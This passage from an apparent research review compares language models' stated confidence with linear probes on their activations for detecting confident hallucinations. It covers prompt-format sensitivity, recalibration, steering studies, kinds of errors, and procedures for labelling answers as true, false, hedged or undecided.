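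The recorded confidence also depends on the rule for reading replies. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) takes the first valid percentage in the reply. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one percentage. If the model writes "There's a 5% chance I'm wrong, so 95%", the first rule records 5% and the second records nothing.

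### Changes of format and wording

If stated confidence measured one stable quantity, different ways of asking should put the answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics, which gives 15,000 combinations of model and question. For each, they asked for confidence in three formats:

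- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

Before running the study, they set a target. The rank correlation between any two formats should be at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results fell far short:

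| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and labels | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Bunching partly explains the low rank correlations. The stated confidence was 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 replies, and the third format allows only two responses. Scales this coarse lower rank correlations even when a model is fairly consistent. But bunching doesn't explain why the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated at least 90%. Under the third format's rules, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* exceeds two thirds.

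Ghosh and colleagues describe their templates as slightly different, but betting under a scoring rule is a different task from giving a rating, and they tested only small models from one family. Milder changes seem to have less effect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for stated confidence of 0.913 when the confidence prompt was reworded, compared with 0.986 when only the question prompt was reworded. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones, especially when they had to choose among graded words. This is consistent with the poor results of the small Qwen models, and prompt sensitivity may therefore be worst in the models that researchers most often probe.

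Some changes to a prompt's wording alter the stated confidence without making it more informative. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 models with the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Opening the prompt with criticism, approval or irrelevant text could raise the stated confidence but didn't bring it closer to those probabilities. The two were only weakly correlated to begin with, at 0.135 on average.

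Output-level scores also depend on the context in which they are measured. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probability in different contexts. The AUROC of token probability averaged 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 inside the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence, at 0.70, therefore did better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second.

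### Whether asking disturbs the state

Asking a model for a rating might also change what the rating is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined this for four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained a probe for each state. At every turn, separately from the main conversation, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was.

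The probe's score at the start of the reply to the rating question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the reply to the real next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous response moved the score just as much, so any abrupt question apparently causes the shift, whether or not it mentions feelings.

The rating was only weakly related to the probe's score on the response before the question. A rise of one standard deviation in the probe's score went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. When the probe was read after the question, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use this information. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe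 than to every other probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. This was the case for happiness in five of the eight models, but for the other three states in only 4 of 24 combinations.

These findings may not carry over to confidence. The study didn't measure it, and there is direct evidence that it works differently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* locates the information behind Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence at the line break just after the answer, before the model has reached the request for a rating. When researchers replaced the activations there with those from an answer the model had rated low, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models retrieve affective states from earlier text in this way.

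Unlike reported happiness, stated confidence can be checked against whether the model's answers are correct. If high ratings go with correct answers, the rating is a useful detector even if asking for it changed some internal state.

Reading the probe on the answer's activations, before asking the model how confident it is, keeps the probe's signal separate from the stated confidence. The confidence question can't alter the activations on an answer that precedes it, but it does affect the activations from which the model writes its rating. A probe that reads those later activations may pick up the effect of the question, or the rating itself.

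### Confidence before and after solving

Kale asked for confidence twice, once before the model attempted a problem and once after it had answered. The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics, and the models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. For the two commercial models the AUROCs were:

| Domain | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
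|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Asking a model for its confidence after it answers, rather than before, usually helps a little. In the open models, AUROC rose in all fifteen combinations of model and domain, by 0.02 to 0.08. GPT-5.4's gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and Claude ranked its answers on logic better when asked beforehand. The only large gain is Claude's on mathematics, where its confidence stated in advance was no better than guessing. That makes sense, because a model that has written out a solution has much more information than one that has only read the problem.

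The two prompts differ in content as well as timing. Only the earlier one includes advice to consider the number of steps and the ways the model might fail, and that advice could account for some of the difference in results.

Kale then trained linear probes on the open models' activations, taken at the end of each confidence prompt. After the answer, the probes' AUROC exceeded that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Kale's distillation method trains a second predictor to reproduce the post-answer probe's score from activations recorded before the answer. On factual recall, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary pre-answer probe and 0.76 for the post-answer probe. It could save computation in a system that has to decide whether to attempt a question. Hallucination detection takes place after the model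 has answered, so the post-answer signals are the relevant ones.

### A fair opponent for the probe

Kale's probes were trained on labelled answers, and their best layer was selected on validation data. Stated confidence came from a single prompt, with no selection among prompts and no correction of the stated values. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of the labels and the activations.

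To compare the two signals fairly, researchers should tune stated confidence on the same data as the probe. They should collect it under several prompts and recalibrate the scores from each on the answers used to train the probe. They should then choose the best prompt on the validation answers used to choose the probe's layer, before scoring both signals on the test answers. The prompts should differ in format as well as wording. They could include a scale from 0 to 20, a set of graded words and a version that attributes the answer to the user. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) includes some plain alternatives, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" and "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" Each prompt requires one short query per answer during selection, but only the chosen prompt has to be run afterwards.

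Recalibration uses answers labelled right or wrong to replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. Suppose a model states 100% for 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 90% for another 100, of which 50 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Here the gaps are 0.20 and 0.40, so the ECE is 0.30. Replacing 100% with 80% and 90% with 50% reduces the ECE on these answers to zero.

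The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A correction that always gives a higher output for a higher input preserves that order and keeps tied scores tied. In the example, the AUROC is 0.66 before and after the correction. If the correction instead replaced both numbers with the overall accuracy of 65%, calibration would still be perfect, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

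A probe's lead in calibration over raw stated confidence is weak evidence for the probe, because recalibrating the stated confidence on a few labelled examples might remove it. Such recalibration can't remove a lead in AUROC, though a better prompt might. Kale's AUROC gains are therefore the more interesting result, but they might shrink if the probe were compared with the best of several prompts.

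Ghosh and colleagues show how misleading calibration alone can be. They recalibrated three signals and compared them on 842 questions, 28% of which the models had answered correctly. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, five labels | 0.037 | 0.032 |
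| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration and the worst resolution, because its recalibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy. The probe in this comparison was trained to predict whether repeated answers would disagree rather than whether they were correct, so a probe trained on correctness might do better.

Recalibration can change the AUROC when researchers fit a separate correction for each dataset and then pool the answers. The correction raises every score on an easy dataset and lowers every score on a hard one, which reorders answers across the datasets. When Ghosh and colleagues corrected each combination of model and dataset separately, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe's scores rose from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected how hard each dataset was. Computing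 the AUROC within each dataset avoids this reordering.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

With enough labels, researchers can train the model itself rather than only correct the number it states. Yax and colleagues did this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They added low-rank adapters and a linear probe at the end of the network, and trained both to predict the probability that the model would assign to the correct option. The prediction came before the answer, and the test questions covered topics excluded from training.

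Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison between stated confidence and the probe is unfair because the untrained models received one prompt as raw text, without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models expect, and had only five tokens to reply. Yax and colleagues use the figures only to show that the training worked. Their main question is what the models had learned.

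They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *pⱼ* is the probability of option *j*. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right (accuracy 0.97) or wrong (accuracy 0.01).

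On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Confidence also shifted to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with science or medical questions. Across individual questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

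Accuracy and consistency usually go together in a competent model, so the correlation with accuracy stayed high. But a model that reliably picks the same wrong option is consistent without being accurate. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high for many of these errors. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy was often lower.

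If the model answers 1847 every time it is asked for the chemist's birth year, a confidence score that tracks consistency will be high, and training on accuracy in another field won't lower it. Wang found that 19% of one model's answers about company filings were wrong and unanimous, which suggests that such errors can be common. The problem applies to probes too, since Yax and colleagues obtained the trained confidence from a probe. A probe with a high AUROC on familiar topics may have learned which of those topics the model gets wrong, and on new topics it may do little more than measure agreement among repeated answers.

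Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a false belief in the same way as a true one, so that nothing inside it indicates the error. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it covers only small models and multiple-choice questions, and the probe read the activations before the model had answered.

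## Why the two signals disagree, and on which errors

Suppose a model answers "1847" and states 95% confidence, while a probe gives that answer a 30% chance of being right. The model's activations may contain information about its accuracy that doesn't affect the confidence it states. Or the probe may have learned from its labels which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and the model could be trained to reflect this in its stated confidence too. If the first explanation is right, a probe should catch some errors that stated confidence would miss however much it was improved.

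### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the first explanation. They studied 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on four datasets of mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. Each model solved the problems in one condition and, in another, rated its chance of solving them from 0 to 100 without doing so. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model was right over 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. On new questions, the accuracy probe for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

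Cosine similarity measures how nearly the two probes' weight vectors, *u* and *v*, point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two Qwen probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it when it writes the number.

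A cosine near zero doesn't establish this by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and so are some probes for the same property. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two nearly perfect detectors for whether an entity exists, and the cosine between them was only 0.11.

Probes at right angles can also give correlated scores. The correlation between the scores *u* · *h* and *v* · *h* is

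$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers and both equal the difficulty of the question. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first number, and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads only the second. Their cosine is 0, but they give every question the same score.

Miao and Ungar ran further checks that address most of this worry by showing that the two signals overlap only weakly. They found ten directions in the activations for each signal. After they removed the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and after they removed the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. They also searched for the combinations of directions whose scores correlated most strongly, and the highest correlation at any layer was 0.40.

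The model gave all these ratings before answering, so they measure its confidence that it can answer the question, not its confidence in a particular answer. The separation might be smaller for confidence stated after an answer, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced to activations just after the answer.

The relation between the signals also changed with the prompt. For this test, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as the difference between the mean activations for high and low values. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to 0.26. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so a shift towards high confidence was partly a shift towards low accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that activations reflecting effort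 on a hard problem raise the rating.

That explanation doesn't fit the design very well. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and then the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Asking for both tasks seems to be enough to reverse the cosine. A negative cosine doesn't mean that the stated numbers rank answers backwards, however. Kim and Kang's models also gave a rating and a solution in one reply, and their stated confidence still ranked answers better than chance.

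### Steering what the model states

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar added different notes to the same question, some written to encourage extreme caution and others to encourage confidence. They then subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Because the question stayed the same, its difficulty could not explain the difference.

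Adding this direction raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B's mean rating on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest subtraction tested and 86% with the strongest addition. A direction found on mathematics also worked on the other three datasets, although it affected Qwen's ratings much less than the other two models'.

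Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set how much to steer on each question, so that the model would state roughly the confidence the probe predicted. On mathematics, the expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These are large improvements, but the new information comes from the probe. Steering makes the model state the probe's estimate, which a developer could instead show to the user directly. Miao and Ungar compared the steered ratings with raw stated confidence and with a method based on varied prompts, but not with recalibrated stated confidence. The experiment is good evidence that the confidence direction affects what the model states, but weaker evidence that the model could have stated the better number without help.

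Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar direction for doubt expressed in words. They used a judge model to score how uncertain each answer sounded, then subtracted the mean activations for the questions with the most assured answers from the mean for those with the most hedged answers. The directions from three sets of questions were closely aligned from the middle layers onwards, and adding them to the activations made all three models tested hedge more.

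Semantic entropy is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between semantic entropy and this expressed doubt was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, three sets of short factual questions. The PopQA correlation is probably weak partly because the model declined to answer 43% of the time. Repeated replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is low even though they express a great deal of doubt.

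Ji and colleagues then steered the models to hedge more when semantic entropy was high. Averaged over the three datasets, confident hallucinations fell from 32% to 22% of Llama's responses. Abstentions rose from 19% to 28%, and correct answers fell from 49% to 46%. The method therefore mostly turned false claims into abstentions or hedged answers. It doesn't affect consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong year every time has low semantic entropy and so isn't steered to hedge.

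### Hidden knowledge or better-placed doubt

A probe can beat a model's outputs without revealing that the model "knew" the right answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made this point with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. They compared linear probes with the probability that each model's output gave to an answer, using yes-or-no questions, science questions with two options and claims to judge true or false. They distinguished three patterns of disagreement:

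- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word without attributing any intention to the model.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration, because it gave moderate probabilities to uncertain answers where the output was badly overconfident. If probes succeeded by uncovering knowledge absent from the outputs, "deception" should have been common, but it was rare on the yes-or-no and science questions. It was more frequent on the true-or-false claims, but the probe also made many errors of its own there.

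The outputs also contained information that the probe missed. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time, the probe was right 88.6% of the time, and a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time. Some of the probe's lead came from training on labelled answers. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions with correct answers, its outputs beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on the yes-or-no questions.

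To catch errors, a probe may only need to be less confident in false answers than in true ones. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in both a true answer and a false one, and a probe gives them probabilities of 80% and 50%. The probe hasn't identified the false answer as false, but a threshold at 65% separates the two. Liu and colleagues' finding therefore limits what we can infer about the model's knowledge from a successful probe, but not how useful the probe is as a detector. They compared probes with output probabilities, so their finding doesn't show how much of a probe's advantage over stated confidence has the same explanation.

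### Three causes of confident error

Whether the activations contain any sign of doubt should depend on why the model went wrong. The chemist's false birth year could have at least three causes:

| Cause | How the model comes to answer 1847 | Expected trace in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | It learned almost nothing about the chemist and produces a plausible year | Weak recall of anything connected with the name |
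| Misconception | Its training text repeated the misprinted year | Strong recall, much as for a true fact |
| Slip | It normally answers 1852, but something in this prompt leads it to 1847 | Some trace of the correct year or of a conflict |

On this account, a probe should catch inventions most easily and misconceptions least easily. Slips should fall in between, depending on whether the activations still contain information about the correct year when the model writes the wrong one. Stated confidence could in principle reflect the same information, but the models that Ferrando and colleagues tested tended to say they knew an entity even when their activations indicated that it was unfamiliar. A probe may therefore have an advantage over stated confidence on inventions.

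Repeating the question should also give different results for the three causes. An invented year will often change from one attempt to the next, while a learned misprint will usually stay the same. A slip may recur on every attempt with one prompt and disappear with another. A study that counts an answer as confident only when repeated attempts agree will therefore exclude many inventions and keep most misconceptions.

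### The recall objection

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that activations show whether a model recalled something about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong, but it has used a real association between Obama and the city. It has no such association to use when it makes up a name for an obscure person's father. Cheang and colleagues sorted the wrong completions into associated and unassociated errors by how heavily each relied on the model's representation of the subject.

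Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the network. In Llama, the subject's activations had almost the same average size for both, and a similar amount of information passed from the subject to the last token, where the model chooses its answer. For unassociated errors, the subject's activations were smaller and less information reached the last token.

A probe on the last token therefore detected unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, but reached only 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors. Training on both kinds of error together also lowered the probe's AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.

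The kind of error depended on how well known the subject was. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Associated errors rose to 14% among popular subjects. A probe that has mainly learned to detect unfamiliar names could do well on obscure people but miss errors about famous people, which more readers are likely to encounter.

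Training the models to refuse had a similar limit. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated questions but only 28% of associated ones, about the same rate at which it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Even after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the associated errors, whose activations depend on the subject and share no pattern for the model to learn.

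The objection matters for confident hallucinations. Models tended to spread output probability over many candidate answers when they made unassociated errors, and to concentrate it on a few when they made associated errors. A test that keeps only answers with high output probability would therefore remove many of the errors that probes find easily and keep the harder ones. The effect of selecting by stated confidence is less clear, because Cheang and colleagues didn't measure it. A model might well state 95% confidence in an invented name even if its output probabilities were spread widely.

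However, "do not really know" overstates the result. AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63 are poor for a detector, but they are above chance, so the activations contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. The probe also read last-layer activations from before the model answered, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer's own tokens. Because Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by their reliance on the subject's representation, some of the associated errors' internal resemblance to correct answers follows from the sorting.

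Associated errors may also include both misconceptions and slips. If a model that answered "Chicago" could name Honolulu under a different prompt, its error was a slip, but Cheang and colleagues didn't check for this. A probe could do better on one kind of error than on the other.

In *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point. They asked each question ten times and classed an error as overconfident if all ten answers agreed, or as uncertain if the most common answer appeared fewer than five times. They then offered the model its own wrong answer alongside the correct one. Four models chose the wrong answer in 73% to 86% of the overconfident cases and about half of the uncertain ones.

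Models' tendency to favour their own answers can't explain the difference, because the uncertain errors were also their own. Showing a model the correct fact usually didn't fix an overconfident error, as it often should have if the model had only failed to retrieve a fact it knew. Most of these errors therefore look more like misconceptions than slips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that false or misleading patterns in the training data cause them, but didn't test this.

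In a three-dimensional projection of Llama-3-8B's activations, overconfident errors overlapped with correct answers, while uncertain errors formed a more distinct group. This is consistent with the recall objection, but such a projection keeps only the directions in which activations vary most. A trained probe can use a direction with much less variation, so the overlap doesn't show that a probe would fail.

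### Slips by a model that knows the answer

Researchers need to test whether the model knows the answer before they can call an error a slip. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six short answers to each question, one made of the most probable tokens and five sampled at random. They counted the answer as known if all six were correct and as unknown if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

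The test treats inventions and misconceptions alike, since neither produces the correct answer. It also separates knowledge from certainty, so that each error has a place on two scales:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer known** | Confident slip | Hesitant slip |
| **Answer unknown** | Confident invention or misconception | Uncertain guess |

Simhi and colleagues then put the known questions into other prompts. Some included a request for accuracy, some were worded like a hesitant user's, and some followed ordinary advice on prompt writing. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across models, datasets and prompt styles, the models answered between 4% and 14% of known questions incorrectly.

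The researchers used steering to check the test for knowledge. For each group of errors, they shifted the model's activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. This adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of slips, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on unknown questions. Most slips remained wrong, but the difference supports the distinction between the two groups.

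Between 9% and 43% of slips had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. The measures were the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. None of these is stated confidence. The cut-offs for high certainty were fairly strict and followed the same rule as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

Models made high-certainty slips on the same questions under different prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the overlap between prompts was 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random samples of slips of the same size. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's slips had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's slips had a probability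 of at least 0.9.

A linear probe kept most of its accuracy on high-certainty slips, whereas methods based on repeated sampling or output entropy did much worse on them than on errors in general. Part of this gap is inevitable, because selecting errors for their high certainty disadvantages any related measure. Still, the probe's steady performance suggests that the activations contain information that certainty measures miss.

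That signal carried over between different ways of causing the slip. When a probe was trained to separate slips from correct answers under one style of prompt, its performance dropped by less than five percentage points under the others. But two models' slips had little overlap, even among questions that both models knew. Researchers therefore need to collect slips from the model they want to monitor rather than reuse a list of another model's errors.

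Slips are the strongest evidence that a model knows more than it states, but they are a small share of errors. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 31% of TriviaQA questions and 64% of Natural Questions. Under the ordinary prompts, it slipped on about 5% and 11% of the questions it knew, or roughly 3% of all questions in each set. If the model also fails the unknown questions under those prompts, slips make up about a tenth of its errors on TriviaQA and a twentieth on Natural Questions. Their share of confident errors could differ, and it may be larger in newer models that know more of the answers.

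### Detecting an error without controlling it

Galeone and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B act on the signal that a probe uses to detect doubtful answers. They asked it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

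The separation was perfect partly because the examples were easy. "Norlandia" looks invented. The size of the name's input vector, before the model had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly. But one component of the network also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal probably reflects familiarity as well as odd spelling.

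Steering with the signal gave mixed results. Galeone and colleagues first used the difference between the mean activations for invented and real entities. This direction detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to fifty times didn't change the number of refusals. A third direction, built from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on questions about real entities.

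The geometry partly explains this. The cosine between the direction built from cautious words and a direction that promotes refusal was 0.12, so a push of 10 units along the first moves the activation only 1.2 units along the second. Turning the steering direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. On a harder set of questions about plausible but made-up things, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real facts.

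But the angle alone doesn't predict behaviour, and Galeone and colleagues warn against using it that way. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly small cosine of 0.20 but still refused every question about an invented entity. Its refusals must depend on a mechanism that these two directions don't capture.

A signal can detect errors without causing them if the signal and the errors have a common cause. Suppose the chemist's name appeared only a few times in the training text. The model may then form a weak representation of the name and also fail to learn the correct birth year. A probe can use the weak representation to predict that the answer will be wrong, even though strengthening the representation wouldn't supply the missing year.

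Stated confidence may be more closely tied to what a model does than the signal a probe reads. *Not One Belief* cites a steering experiment in which Kumaran shifted Gemma models' activations along a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the models later abstained. Stated confidence could have this influence and still be poor at finding errors, and a signal that finds them well may have no effect on the answer.

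The lack of a causal link does matter when circumstances change, because two things that used to occur together may stop doing so. *Not One Belief* tested this in conversations. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, froze its weights and applied it again after the user had replied. On trivia questions that the probe hadn't seen in training, Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the user asked it to answer again. The probe's estimated probability that these answers were correct rose by an average of 0.32. The rise was the same when the user agreed with the wrong answer instead.

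Stated confidence fell by 0.10 over all the questions when the user asked again, so the two signals moved in opposite directions even though the user had supplied no new facts. When the user instead argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on new questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Tran concludes that in this model the frozen probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true.

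The difference in activations between a first and second reply is unlikely to explain the probe's drift alone in Qwen2.5-7B, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels didn't show a comparable rise. The effect was smaller in Llama-3-8B, where the probe's estimate rose by 0.20 after a repeated question and 0.12 after agreement. In four other models the pattern didn't hold on new questions, and in two of them the estimate fell. The study didn't use steering, so it can't show whether the signal helps keep the wrong answer in place. But a probe that works on first answers may fail later in a conversation, so developers who plan to use one there need to test it on later replies too.

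## Labelling answers as true, false, hedged or undecided

To score a probe or a model's stated confidence, researchers first have to decide which answers were false. They can check a single answer, such as a chemist's birth year, against a parish register. When there are thousands of answers, they usually ask another language model to label them, and its mistakes affect every score they compute.

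The labels also have to record whether the model hedged its answer, because grading answers only as right or wrong puts hedged errors and confident errors in the same category.

### A labelling procedure

These steps work for both short and long answers:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact. "Born in Lyon in 1847" contains two, a place and a year.
2. Mark commitment before looking anything up. A judge reads the question and the answer, without any reference answer, and marks each claim as committed or hedged. If the answer makes no claim about what the question asked, the judge marks an abstention.
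3. Rewrite each claim as a plain statement. "Possibly 1847, but I'm not certain" becomes "The chemist was born in 1847".
4. Check the plain statements. A different judge compares them with evidence, without seeing the original wording, the stated confidence or the probe's score. The judge marks a statement as true if a reliable source supports it, false if a reliable source contradicts it, and undecided if sources are missing or disagree.
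5. Have people recheck a random sample of each label, to estimate how often it is wrong.

Undecided claims stay out of the main comparison, but researchers should report how many there were. They can then repeat the comparison twice, counting all the undecided claims as false and then all of them as true. If the signal that performs better changes, researchers can't tell from these labels which one is better.

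Splitting helps with evasive answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had a model grade the same responses ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but the response claimed that the show never gives the number and that he had been there a very long time. This response is hard to grade as a whole. The procedure above splits it into an abstention about the number and a committed claim that the show doesn't give one, which is false if the reference answer is right.

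Separate judges should label commitment and truth, because knowing one can bias a judgement of the other. A judge who knows that 1847 is wrong may read a hedge into an answer that has none. An assured tone may also make a judge more willing to accept a false answer. Some of the model's most confident errors would then be labelled "true", making its stated confidence look more reliable than it is. To prevent this, the grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore linguistic cues, but removing the cues before the judge sees the claim is safer.

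### Four answers to one question

Suppose the question is when the chemist was born, and the true answer is 1852. The last column gives the grade under the original rules of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

| Answer | Commitment | Truth | SimpleQA grade |
|---|---|---|---|
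| "1852" | committed | true | correct |
| "1847" | committed | false | incorrect |
| "Possibly 1847, but I'm not certain" | hedged | false | incorrect |
| "I don't know" | abstained | no claim to check | not attempted |

Only the unhedged "1847" can be a confident hallucination, and whether it counts as one depends on the confidence the model states. A model can write "1847" without a hedge and then, when asked, give it a 40% chance of being right.

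SimpleQA gives "1847" and "Possibly 1847" the same grade. Its graders ignore hedging when an answer contradicts the reference, and they also accept a hedged answer that is right. This makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but it hides the difference between confident and hedged errors, which matters for detecting confident hallucinations.

Other graders classify hedged answers differently. *Cortex* (2026) places uncertain answers under "not attempted", which could put "Possibly 1847" in the same group as "I don't know". A response that offers both 1847 and 1852 without choosing would probably count as incorrect under SimpleQA's original prompt, but it counts as not attempted under Haas and colleagues' revised prompt. Two studies that report "incorrect" answers may therefore have counted different kinds of answers.

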